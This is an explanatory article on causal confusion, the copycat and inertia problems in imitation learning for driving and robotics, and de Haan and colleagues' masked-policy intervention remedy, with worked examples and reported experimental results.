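# Causal confusion and the copycat problem in imitation learning

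## How a policy learns from demonstrations, and why a good test score can mislead

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods for learning a task from recordings of an expert. Engineers use it for driving software and robot arms, where collecting examples is easier than writing rules for good behaviour. Causal confusion occurs when the system learns to rely on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. It then predicts those actions well on recorded data but behaves badly when it has to act for itself. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) named the problem, though driving researchers had been reporting its symptoms for more than a decade.

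### Behavioural cloning

A policy is a function that maps what a system observes to what it does. For a car, the observation might be a camera image and a speed reading, and the action a steering angle and a throttle or brake level. The expert is the person or program the policy should imitate, often a human driver or someone guiding a robot arm by remote control. A demonstration is a recording of one run by the expert, stored as a sequence of observations, each paired with the action the expert took at that moment.

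Behavioural cloning is the plainest way to use these pairs. It treats them as a supervised learning problem, with the observation as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. The idea goes back to the 1960s. In their survey of the driving branch, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, start from ALVINN, an early neural network that turned road images into steering commands, and pass through PilotNet, a convolutional network that learned from human driving and controlled a car on real roads. In the notation of Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, training looks for

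$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s^*, a^*) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{exp}}} \left[ \ell(\pi(s^*), a^*) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{exp}}$ is the set of demonstrations, $s^*$ is a state the expert was in, $a^*$ is what the expert did there, and $\pi(s^*)$ is what a candidate policy $\pi$ would have done. The loss $\ell$ grows as the two actions move apart, for example as the squared difference between two steering angles, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the recorded state-action pairs. $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration, typically every possible setting of the weights in one neural network. The result $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy in that set with the lowest average loss.

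For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual version maximises the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which means making the recorded actions as probable as possible. Neither version contains a term for reaching the destination or for not hitting anyone. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the final goal is a high reward in the environment, but behavioural cloning optimises something else in the hope that this will also produce a high reward.

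### What changes when the policy acts

The average in the formula runs over situations that the expert got into. Once the policy is driving, its own steering determines the next camera image, and its next decision depends on that image. An engineer therefore wants a low value of $\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[\ell(\pi(s), \pi^*(s))]$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $d_\pi$ is the mixture of states that the policy $\pi$ brings about. Engineers usually can't compute $d_\pi$ in advance, and they can sample it only by running the policy. Behavioural cloning uses the expert's mixture of states instead.

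The difference between the two mixtures is called covariate shift. A slightly wrong steering angle takes the car a little off its line, into a position that the demonstrations rarely show, where the next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the damage that grows with the square of the length of the run, along with two examples of the problem. In the first, a controller learned to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Adding more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. In the second, the expert was a planning program playing Super Mario Bros. that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned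 player often ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no example of that position.

There are two ways to test a policy. Open-loop evaluation feeds it recorded observations and compares its predicted actions with what the expert did, without executing them. This is quick and exactly repeatable. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop evaluation cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover, because the policy's actions never change the observations that follow. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy act, in a simulator or in the world, and scores the results, such as whether the car arrived, how far it got and how often it collided. Each run is called a rollout. Closed-loop evaluation takes longer (hours per model in a driving simulator), and its results vary from run to run.

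In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how far apart the two kinds of score can be. They trained 45 driving models in the CARLA simulator and compared each model's steering error on recorded data with its success rate at reaching goals in a town it had not trained in. In the standard set-up, with one forward-facing camera and the expert's own trajectories, the correlation among the better-scoring half of the models had an absolute value of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. Of two models with similar prediction accuracy, one crashed in every driving trial and the other finished most of them.

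Adding side-facing cameras and deliberate steering noise to the test data raised the correlation to 0.77, presumably because the data then included views from off the expert's path. The models in this study only steered, while the expert controlled the throttle and brake, so the weak correlation is evidence about open-loop testing in general and does not by itself show causal confusion. The correlation is also weak for newer systems. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared seven planners and found a rank correlation of only −0.36 between distance from the expert's trajectory and closed-loop driving score. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but open-loop scores that check for collisions and progress predicted closed-loop driving much better.

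### The brake light

Covariate shift would be a problem even for a policy that relied on all the right inputs. The example that made causal confusion well known, from De Haan and colleagues, involves a policy that relies on the wrong one. It compares two hypothetical networks with the same architecture that learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, and Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake.

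Both models fit the recordings well, but only model B drives well on the road. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, using an effect of braking as though it were the cause. The paper's term for the light is a nuisance variable, meaning something the policy observes that is correlated with the expert's action but does not influence it.

An invented example shows why training leads there. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains ten separate spells of braking, each lasting many frames, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each spell, when the driver is braking but the light is still off, and on the first frame after each spell, when the driver has stopped braking but the light is still on. That makes 20 errors in 1,000 frames, so the rule is 98% accurate even though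 it ignores the road. A model that has to recognise pedestrians at every distance and in all weathers may well score lower.

When the rule controls the car, the light is off at the start of the trip, so the car does not brake. Only braking can turn the light on, so the light stays off and the car never brakes.

Testing on held-out data, the standard way to catch a model that has merely memorised its training examples, does not help here. The held-out recordings come from the same driver in the same car, and the light follows the brake in them exactly as before, so the rule scores 98% on them too. A larger held-out set would only measure that score more precisely. Relying on the light would do no harm in ordinary supervised learning, where the cases a model meets in use are of the same kind as those in its test.

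The fault would show up if someone set the light by hand and watched whether the expert's foot moved. Recordings of normal driving contain no such intervention.

The car is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues built working versions of it. They took five standard control tasks, including the video game Pong, and added the previous action to what the policy observes. In the video games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without this addition. In Pong, the network given the number had lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when it played. Across the tasks, the networks with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never caught up. Because the researchers added the nuisance variable on purpose, these experiments show that the failure can happen,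 but not how often it happens when nobody sets it up.

### Why policies need a memory

Covering up the dashboard, as model B's designers did, works when someone knows which part of the input to hide. The problem is harder when the policy needs the misleading information.

A single camera frame does not show how fast the car ahead is moving or whether there is a vehicle alongside. This is called partial observation. The policy receives only an observation $o_t = f(s_t)$ of the full state of the world $s_t$ at time $t$, and many different states produce the same observation. Two identical frames of a car thirty metres ahead may require opposite actions, depending on whether that car is pulling away or stopping.

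Some robot manipulation tasks also require memory of earlier steps. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a robot put two lemons into a bowl and then press a button. The bowl hides each lemon as soon as it drops in, so the view after one lemon is the same as the view after none or two. *Workspace Models* (2026) reduces the difficulty to a toy problem, in which an agent receives a single brief signal about which of two goals to move to. If the agent's memory no longer includes the moment of the signal, it can only guess.

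A history-conditioned policy receives a window of the last $H$ observations, $[o_t, o_{t-1}, \ldots, o_{t-H+1}]$, instead of $o_t$ alone. It can use the window to work out speeds and remember things it saw earlier, such as lemons. However, past frames also reveal the previous action. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the policy can score well by repeating the previous action, which is called the copycat problem.

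Dequan Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in the game Grand Theft Auto V, in results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce. Two networks learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's own past path as input. The network with the history did better on held-out data, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving, however, it covered a little over half the distance of the other network and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also collided more often, 6.49 against 3.38 on average, though the spreads around those averages overlap.

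Results like these have had a lasting effect on practice. Sobol Mark and colleagues observe that the best-performing robot policies still tend to condition only on the current observation, which limits them to tasks that don't require information from earlier observations.

### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is the standard alternative to training once on a fixed set of recordings. Ross and colleagues train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations, let it act, and ask the expert for the right action in each state it reached. They add those answers to the data, train again, and repeat the process for as many rounds as needed. On the floating kart track, the policy stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds.

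DAgger is an on-policy method, meaning the learner trains on states it reached by its own actions. Other on-policy methods don't need an expert to be available during training. They compare the learner's rollouts, in the environment or a simulator, with the demonstrations. Off-policy methods, of which behavioural cloning is the main example, use only the expert's recorded demonstrations.

The distinction matters in practice because on-policy training is often expensive or unsafe. For a self-driving car, it means letting a partly trained policy drive. Spencer and colleagues also note that it is hard for an expert to supply correct actions without being in control.

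### Five accounts of the failure

Researchers agree that a policy can predict the expert's actions well and then behave badly, but they disagree about the cause and therefore about the remedy. De Haan and colleagues hold that the learner has the wrong causal model of the expert, and that interventions can find the right one. Spencer and colleagues argue that the failure is covariate shift, made worse because a policy's actions affect its own later inputs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, and Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, argue that the expert knew something the learner cannot see, and that the learner goes wrong by treating its own past actions as evidence about it. Wen and colleagues regard the previous action as a known shortcut and propose training the policy not to use it, with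 only the recorded demonstrations. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the failure to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations contain very few of them.

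## The copycat and inertia problems as observed

The observations that all five accounts have to explain mostly concern policies that carry on with whatever they are already doing.

### A car at a red light

Wen and colleagues explain the copycat problem with a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. The car can only brake or press the throttle. Suppose the expert brakes for the first 60 steps of a 100-step recording and presses the throttle for the other 40. A copycat policy ignores the light and repeats the expert's previous action. It has nothing to copy at step 1, so it predicts only steps 2 to 100, and 98 of those 99 predictions are correct. Its one error is at step 61, when the expert switches to the throttle.

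Copying the previous action would score the same whether the light changed at step 20 or step 90. Recording the same wait ten times as often would raise the score, because the 1,000 steps would still contain only one switch and copying would be right 998 times out of 999.

When the policy drives the car itself, it can only repeat its own previous action. The car starts with the brake on, so the policy keeps braking and the car never moves. On the recording, the policy's only wrong prediction was at the step where the car started moving.

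Wen and colleagues propose that the problem arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover the expert's past actions from its inputs. Driving usually meets the first condition.

The second condition is easy to overlook because the policy can meet it without receiving a list of past actions. Two successive camera frames are enough. If the objects ahead have grown larger between the frames, the car was moving forward, and if the whole scene has slid to the left, the car was turning right. A policy that receives one frame at a time usually can't infer the past action unless something else in its input reveals it, as the brake light does.

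### Early reports from driving

The argument about successive frames is older than the term "copycat". In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2006), LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a network to steer a 50-centimetre truck around obstacles. The training data were 95,000 pairs of images from the truck's two cameras and the steering angles chosen by a human driver. The network received one pair at a time and had no memory.

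Several successive frames would have helped the truck detect nearby obstacles, but the researchers decided against using them. Steering changes smoothly, so the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle very well, and a network can infer that rate from successive frames. They expected such a network to repeat the turn it was already making, so that the truck "would simply turn in circles". They reported no experiment with multiple frames to test this prediction.

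In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) modelled highway drivers using recordings of traffic on two Californian highways. The input was 51 numbers, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and its distance from surrounding vehicles. When they added the previous action to the inputs, the policies relied on it too much and neglected the rest.

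The researchers then replaced the previous action with random noise early in training, presumably to make the networks learn to use the other inputs first. The previous action still made the policies worse, so they left it out. They gave no figures for the size of the effect.

*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for the Grand Theft Auto V experiment that de Haan and colleagues reproduced. Wang, Devin and colleagues trained networks on 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system. Each network received the front camera image and an overhead view of nearby vehicles and pedestrians that software generated from that image. In some versions, the overhead view also showed the car's recent path. They tested each network in eight places not seen in training, with ten runs of about ten minutes of game time in each.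 If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

| Overhead view | Car's own path shown | Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | Average distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel at the top | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel at the top | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
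| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Showing the path improved the prediction score and shortened the distance between interventions in both versions of the view. The absolute distances are hard to interpret because the same results include a rate of 1.30 interventions per 100 metres for the best network, which would mean one about every 77 metres rather than every 269. The agreement between the two views is better evidence than any single figure.

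Adding a road map as another extra input also shortened the distance, to 218.94 in the direction-of-travel view. However, it made the perplexity slightly worse, at 1.010, so a developer who looked only at recorded data would have had no reason to add it. The car's own path was more misleading because it improved the offline score.

Lack of practice in recovering from mistakes doesn't seem to fully explain the failure, because the training data included recoveries. Every 30 seconds, the researchers added noise to the expert's controls and recorded how it recovered, leaving the noisy actions out of the data. They attributed the failure to behavioural cloning, which they described as prone to overfitting to the expert's data.

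### The inertia problem

A car can get stuck even when its policy sees only one image at a time. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes a policy that receives a camera image, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the car's current speed. The policy needs the speed, which a single image doesn't show. But speed also indicates earlier actions, since a stationary car has usually been braking.

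In the training data, a car that has stopped, for example at a red light, almost always stays stopped in the next frame. The network therefore learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. When it drives, it stops too often and has difficulty starting again. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem.

"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" studied the inertia problem in the CARLA simulator with a new benchmark called NoCrash. The original CARLA benchmark counted a trip as a success if the car reached its goal, whatever it hit on the way. In NoCrash, the car fails if it has a collision above a set severity or runs out of time. The three tasks, set in an empty town, regular traffic and dense traffic, have 25 trips each. The tests covered the training town and a new town, in both familiar and new weather. Running a red light doesn't end a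 trip, but is counted separately.

The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. The researchers recorded more than 400 hours of its driving in one town and filtered them down to a 100-hour dataset. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, repeating the training with four random seeds. The networks trained on 10 hours did best in most scenarios, especially in dense traffic and in unfamiliar conditions.

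To measure inertia, they counted the trips that failed because the car had stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. The table shows the results for the empty town, which has no other vehicles or pedestrians to wait for.

| Test conditions (empty town) | Success, 10 hours of data | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
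|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

The extra data hurt performance mainly in the last row, where both the town and the weather were new. With regular traffic in those conditions, timeouts also rose, from 6% to 28%. But in the new town with familiar weather, the extra data reduced timeouts.

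Greater caution probably does not explain why the car stands still. In the new town and weather, the network trained on 100 hours of data ran 78% of red lights, compared with 64% for the one trained on 10 hours. But in the training conditions, the extra data reduced violations from 47% to 27%.

Codevilla and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the data. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours mainly add more of the same. The researchers also added noise to the expert's steering so that the data would include recoveries from drifting off course. Because the noise affected only the steering, it would not have produced examples of a car starting again after stopping for no reason.

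The results also depend on the random seed. Two networks trained on the same 10 hours that differed only in seed drove quite differently in dense traffic. One had more collisions, while the other stopped a lot, even when nothing was in its way. The percentages in the table average three runs of the benchmark, which does not remove differences between training runs, so an unlucky seed may account for part of the jump from 4% to 42%. The general trend is more certain, because inertia failures also became more common with more data in a separate set of networks without pretraining on ordinary photographs, averaged over four training runs.

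To address this, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's current speed from the image. The speed prediction and the controls use the same image features, so training on both forces those features to carry information related to speed, such as the free space ahead or the state of a traffic light. The controls can then depend less on the speed reading, although the network still receives it.

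In the new town and weather, adding the speed-prediction output raised the success rate from 66% to 90% in the empty town, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The researchers gave the largest benefit as 14 points, but the gain in the empty town is 24. They said this was not a final solution, as they still saw cars getting stuck. The networks in the table above already had the speed-prediction output, including the one that timed out on 42% of its trips.

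Inertia was only one of several types of failure. In dense traffic in the new town and weather, the network trained on 10 hours of data ended 37% of its trips by hitting another vehicle.

### Measuring how much a policy copies

Copycat behaviour is easy to recognise in a car that won't leave a traffic light, but a walking robot that copies its own previous actions may just look clumsy. Wen and colleagues therefore devised a test that uses only the sequence of actions. They applied it to six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Five involve moving a body with legs, and the sixth, Reacher, moving an arm to a target.

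The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward signal, and had access to the full state of the body. The clones received only the current and previous joint positions, without velocities or external forces. From these positions they could estimate the missing velocities, but they could also infer the previous action.

The diagnostic uses recordings of the expert's actions in a task and of the clone's actions while it controls the body. For each policy, a small network learns to predict the next action from the previous nine, without any information about the body or its surroundings. The network is then scored by its mean squared error on unseen trajectories. A low error means that past actions almost determine the next one, which leaves little room for the policy to respond to anything else.

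In Hopper, where a one-legged body has to hop forward, the error was 8.60 thousandths for the expert and 1.07 thousandths for the clone. The clone was more predictable than the expert in every task. The last column below shows the clone's reward as a share of the expert's, calculated from the rewards that Wen and colleagues report.

| Task | Prediction error, expert | Prediction error, clone | Expert's error divided by clone's | Clone's share of expert's reward |
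|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 | 38.5 | 11% |
| Hopper | 0.00860 | 0.00107 | 8.0 | 16% |
| Walker2d | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 24% |
| Reacher | 0.0000146 | 0.0000032 | 4.6 | Rewards are negative |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 | 61% |

In Ant, the sixth task, the clone had an error of 0.0066 and earned 75% of the expert's reward. Wen and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the ratio between the clone's and the expert's errors against the clone's share of the expert's reward. Clones whose actions were much more predictable than the expert's tended to earn less.

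This correlation across six very different bodies could have other causes. A humanoid that has fallen over may produce monotonous actions because its situation has stopped changing, in which case the failure causes the predictability. The expert may also look less predictable because policies trained by reinforcement learning often add random variation to their actions, which a clone trained to minimise squared error would average out.

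Better evidence that copying is harmful comes from changing how much a policy copies. Wen and colleagues' adversarial training method, designed to reduce copying, made the clones' actions less predictable and raised their reward in all six tasks.

The clones' behaviour also fits the diagnosis. A Walker2d clone kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell. Some HalfCheetah clones never moved from their resting position, much like the car at the light.

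History isn't always harmful. In the same experiments, the clone that received two observations earned more reward than the clone that received only the current one in five of the six tasks. The average rose from −38 to 820 in HalfCheetah and from 363 to 592 in Walker2d. Reward fell only in Humanoid, from 587 to 565, which is well within the variation between runs, even though the error on held-out demonstrations improved from 0.571 to 0.547. The clones with history still earned far less than the expert in most tasks, so the copycat problem appears here mainly as a failure to benefit fully from the extra information.

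### Swapping a policy's inputs

Another way to detect copying is to change one input and see whether the action changes too. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, did this with a policy trained by behavioural cloning on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight to fly a simulated drone through forests. On held-out frames, the median error in the policy's next velocity command was 0.02 metres per second, but when it flew the drone, it failed all 60 missions.

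The policy's inputs included a camera image, the goal and the last command sent to the drone. In recorded frames, Lee replaced one of these inputs with the corresponding input from another frame. Replacing the last command changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second and brought it to within 0.31 of the expert's command in the other frame, whereas the expert's commands in two different frames typically differed by 1.13. Replacing the image or the goal changed the output by only 0.01, so on these frames the policy made almost no use of the positions of the trees or the goal.

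Lee then withheld the last command from the policy, which began to copy the drone's measured velocity instead. Hiding a known shortcut, such as the brake light, may therefore just lead the policy to use the next best one. Lee's results come from a simulator, with one training run per version of the policy, but the swap measures reliance on the last command directly, while most earlier reports had to infer it from bad driving.

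### Whether recent policies still get stuck

Robot arms can also have trouble starting. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares four policies on a low-cost arm and finds that two, SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy, often fail because the arm never begins to move. The recordings of a human operator typically start with a short idle period. Holding still is the correct prediction during that period, so a policy that never moves scores well there. The test recordings contain no case of an arm that should have started and didn't, because the operator always moved eventually.

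When the researchers cut the idle period from the recordings, the success rate on the real arm rose from 5% to 49%, while the validation scores became slightly worse. They compare this with the inertia problem in driving. The camera images still had some effect on whether the arm moved. In a separate test, the same Diffusion Policy networks, trained on the uncut recordings, started to move in 16 of 50 attempts under bright light and 2 of 50 in dim light.

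The evidence on driving policies from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites work in which planners barely changed their output when camera images were badly corrupted but reacted strongly to changes in the car's reported speed, and *CausalVAD* (2026) still treats inertia as a shortcut that a new planner has to avoid. These results suggest that planners still depend on the car's own motion, but they do not measure how often a stopped car fails to start moving again.

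## The view that the learner has the wrong causal model

De Haan and colleagues argue that cloned policies often fail because they respond to inputs that the expert did not respond to. On this view, much of the harm from covariate shift comes through those inputs. Their remedy is to find out which inputs the expert used and hide the rest from the policy.

### The causal graph of imitation

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, the observation at time $t$ consists of $n$ variables, $X_1^t, \ldots, X_n^t$, and $A^t$ is the expert's action. The previous observation and action, written together as $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, have arrows to all $n$ variables. Only some of those variables have an arrow to $A^t$. These are the causes of the expert's action, and the learner has to distinguish them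 from the rest, which are nuisance variables.

In the driving example, the pedestrian's position and the brake light both depend on what happened a moment ago, but only the pedestrian's position directly affects whether the driver brakes. The light is still correlated with braking, because the events that lit it (a pedestrian stepped out and the driver braked) usually mean that the driver is braking now too. De Haan and colleagues therefore call $Z^t$ a confounder, a variable that influences both the observation and the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues deny that anything here is confounded, as the next section discusses.

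The graph assumes that the learner observes everything the expert acted on. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) describes this as a setting where the expert and the imitator see the same things, and the imitator lacks only the causal diagram. Hiding an input from the policy can then solve the problem, because the policy has more information than it needs.

When the policy takes over, its own actions replace the expert's in $Z^t$, and the brake light no longer correlates with the right action as it did in the recordings. The link between the pedestrian and the right action remains, because it comes from how the expert drives. On this view, a policy that used only the true causes would therefore keep working in the new conditions.

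### Observing and intervening

Kaddour and colleagues explain the difference between observing and intervening using the example of a farmer who wants to know how a lawn sprinkler affects the slipperiness of a pavement. The farmer could look up the days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, which would give $p(s \mid d)$, the probability of slipperiness $s$ given an *observed* sprinkler time $d$. But the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, so those days are not typical. The farmer could instead turn the sprinkler on for ten minutes whatever the season, which would give $p(s \mid do(d))$, where $do$ marks a value that someone set by hand.

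In the graph, setting a variable by hand removes the arrows that point into it, since its usual causes no longer determine it. Behavioural cloning estimates $p(A \mid X)$, the distribution of the expert's actions given the recorded observations. De Haan and colleagues want $p(A \mid do(X))$, the distribution of actions the expert would take if someone set the observation by hand. These differ for the brake light because a lit light predicts braking in the recordings, but switching it on by hand would not make the driver brake.

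Their Proposition 1 concerns a learner that gets all of these interventions right. Let $G^*$ be the expert's causal graph and $\hat{G}$ the learner's. If

$$p_{G^*}(A \mid do(X)) = p_{\hat{G}}(A \mid do(X)) \quad \text{for every } X \text{ and } A,$$

and the learner's model is faithful, then $\hat{G} = G^*$. A model is faithful when its graph accounts for every independence in its probabilities, so that two variables with a connection in the graph are never independent by coincidence.

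The proof relies on the fact that, once all the observed variables are set by intervention, $X_i$ can be related to the action only through a direct arrow from $X_i$ to $A$. Two models that agree on every intervention therefore agree on which variables the action depends on, so they have the same arrows into $A$. Faithfulness excludes arrows that have no effect. Without it, a learner's graph could include the brake light while its function ignored it, and the learner would behave exactly like the expert despite having the wrong graph.

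The proposition shows that a learner can't match the expert under every intervention while relying on the wrong inputs. The right inputs may not be enough, though, because a learner with the correct graph can still have a poor estimate of how the expert responds in states that are rare in the demonstrations. The proposition is also about agreement on every possible observation, including combinations that would never occur on a road, and a policy can drive well without matching the expert on all of them.

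### Five tasks with the previous action added

The experiments mentioned earlier, which add the previous action to the learner's input, test this account in five tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Hopper is the one-legged hopping task that Wen and colleagues also used. The other three are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning.

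De Haan and colleagues made two versions of each task. In MountainCar and Hopper, the inputs in the confounded version include the previous action, though the learner isn't told which input this is. The original version replaces the previous action with random noise. Both networks have the same number of inputs, so a difference between them must come from the information in the previous action. In the games, the original version is the normal screen, and the confounded version adds a symbol for the previous action.

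All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the original versions approached the expert's reward, but the confounded versions lagged behind. This lag is easiest to interpret in MountainCar, because the car's position and velocity fully describe the situation. The policy therefore needs no memory, and the previous action adds no information that the expert used.

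Some confounded networks did catch up, presumably because copying the previous action is wrong whenever the expert changes its action. A larger dataset contains more of those moments, which push training toward using the position and velocity. The recordings therefore contain some evidence against relying on the nuisance variable, though perhaps too little.

### Why recorded data do not reveal the causes

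Causal discovery algorithms try to recover a causal graph from recorded data alone. The PC algorithm, a standard one, checks which variables are independent of each other once the values of others are known. In the graph of imitation, a variable $X_i^t$ is a cause of the expert's action $A^t$ if it gives any information about $A^t$ beyond what the past, $Z^t$, already gives.

De Haan and colleagues tried this on the confounded version of MountainCar. They measured mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another.

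| Variable | Information about the expert's action | Information about the action once the past is known |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

In the first column, the previous action looks about as useful as the better of the two causes. In the second, almost no information remains, and the algorithm would conclude that none of the three variables is a cause. The previous action is part of $Z^t$, so its true value in the second column must be zero. The measured 0.027 therefore indicates the size of the estimation error, and both real causes score below it.

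The test fails because the car's movement is deterministic. Its previous position, velocity and action exactly determine its current position and velocity, so the current values add no information once the previous ones are known. This violates faithfulness, because the expert's action depends on the current position and velocity but looks independent of them given the previous values.

De Haan and colleagues point out that the same thing happens whenever part of the observation stays the same throughout a run, such as the frame of the car or a fixed goal. Proposition 1 avoids the difficulty because it is about observations that someone has set by hand, so the past no longer determines them.

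*CIVIL* (2025) gives a simpler version of the same problem, in which a robot learns a linear rule for making coffee from demonstrations where the cup always stands next to a bowl. Suppose the bowl is always 10 cm to the right of the cup. Reaching for the cup and reaching 10 cm to the left of the bowl are then the same movement in every recording, and more such recordings would not distinguish them. The robot works as long as the two objects stay together and misses the cup when someone moves the bowl.

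### One network for every possible mask

De Haan and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The first trains a policy for every possible causal graph. Each of the $n$ variables either is or isn't a cause, so there are $2^n$ graphs, and each can be written as a list $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones. The list is a mask, with a 1 for every variable the policy may use.

Training $2^n$ separate networks would be hopeless for all but the smallest $n$, so a single network $f_\phi$ covers them all:

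$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication of the two lists, which sets every hidden variable to zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish a hidden variable from one whose value happens to be zero. At each training step, the procedure draws a mask uniformly at random and adjusts the network to predict the expert's action from the variables left visible. This stage uses only the recorded demonstrations.

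The second stage is a search for the best mask, which de Haan and colleagues call targeted intervention. It has two modes. In policy execution, the policy acts in the environment with one mask for a whole run, and the search records the total reward. It then fits a linear model in which each variable adds or subtracts a fixed amount, $\langle w, G \rangle + b$, where $w$ is a list of $n$ weights, $\langle w, G \rangle$ is the sum of the weights of the visible variables and $b$ is a constant. The next mask comes from a distribution that favours variables with high weights:

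$$p(G_i = 1) = \sigma(w_i / \tau)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights affect the probabilities. After a fixed number of runs, the search returns the most probable mask. The network's own weights don't change during the search.

The confounded version of MountainCar has three variables, so there are eight masks. Suppose the car loses one point for every step until it gets out of the valley, a run stops after 200 steps, and each mask has had one run. The rewards here are invented.

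| Variables the policy can see | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | −200 |
| Position | −200 |
| Velocity | −150 |
| Previous action | −200 |
| Position and velocity | −120 |
| Position and previous action | −190 |
| Velocity and previous action | −180 |
| All three | −180 |

With one run per mask, the fitted weight of a variable is the average reward of the four masks that include it minus the average of the four that don't. For velocity, this is −157.5 − (−197.5) = 40. The weight is 10 for position and −20 for the previous action. The most probable mask includes only the variables with positive weights, so the search keeps position and velocity and hides the previous action. At a temperature of 10, the next run would have a 98% chance of including velocity, a 73% chance of including position and a 12% chance of including the previous action.

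With eight masks, picking the best row of the table would be just as easy as fitting the linear model. The model is useful when there are more variables. With 30, there are more than a billion masks, but only 30 weights and one constant to estimate.

The linear model ignores how variables work together. If the previous action helped a lot when the velocity was hidden but did some harm when the velocity was visible, the previous action's average weight could come out positive. The search would partly correct this, since it soon tries mostly masks that include the velocity.

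Policy execution requires scoring the runs, which ordinary imitation learning does not. De Haan and colleagues stress that one total score per run is enough, without rewards for individual steps. Policy execution also means letting the policy act with bad masks, which would be hard to justify on a public road.

The other mode uses expert queries instead. The procedure first runs the policy with randomly drawn masks and collects the states it reaches. It then selects the states where the masked policies differ most, measured by how far each one's action probabilities are from their average. In the driving example, this might be a state with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off, where a policy that relies on the light would keep going but one that relies on the view of the road would brake. The expert supplies the right action for these states only. The search then scores each mask by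 how well the masked policy's actions match the expert's and fits the same kind of linear model to the scores.

### Results of the search

After tens of runs on MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution earned nearly as much reward as the networks that never saw the previous action. De Haan and colleagues checked the masks and found that the search had kept the true causes and hidden the nuisance variables.

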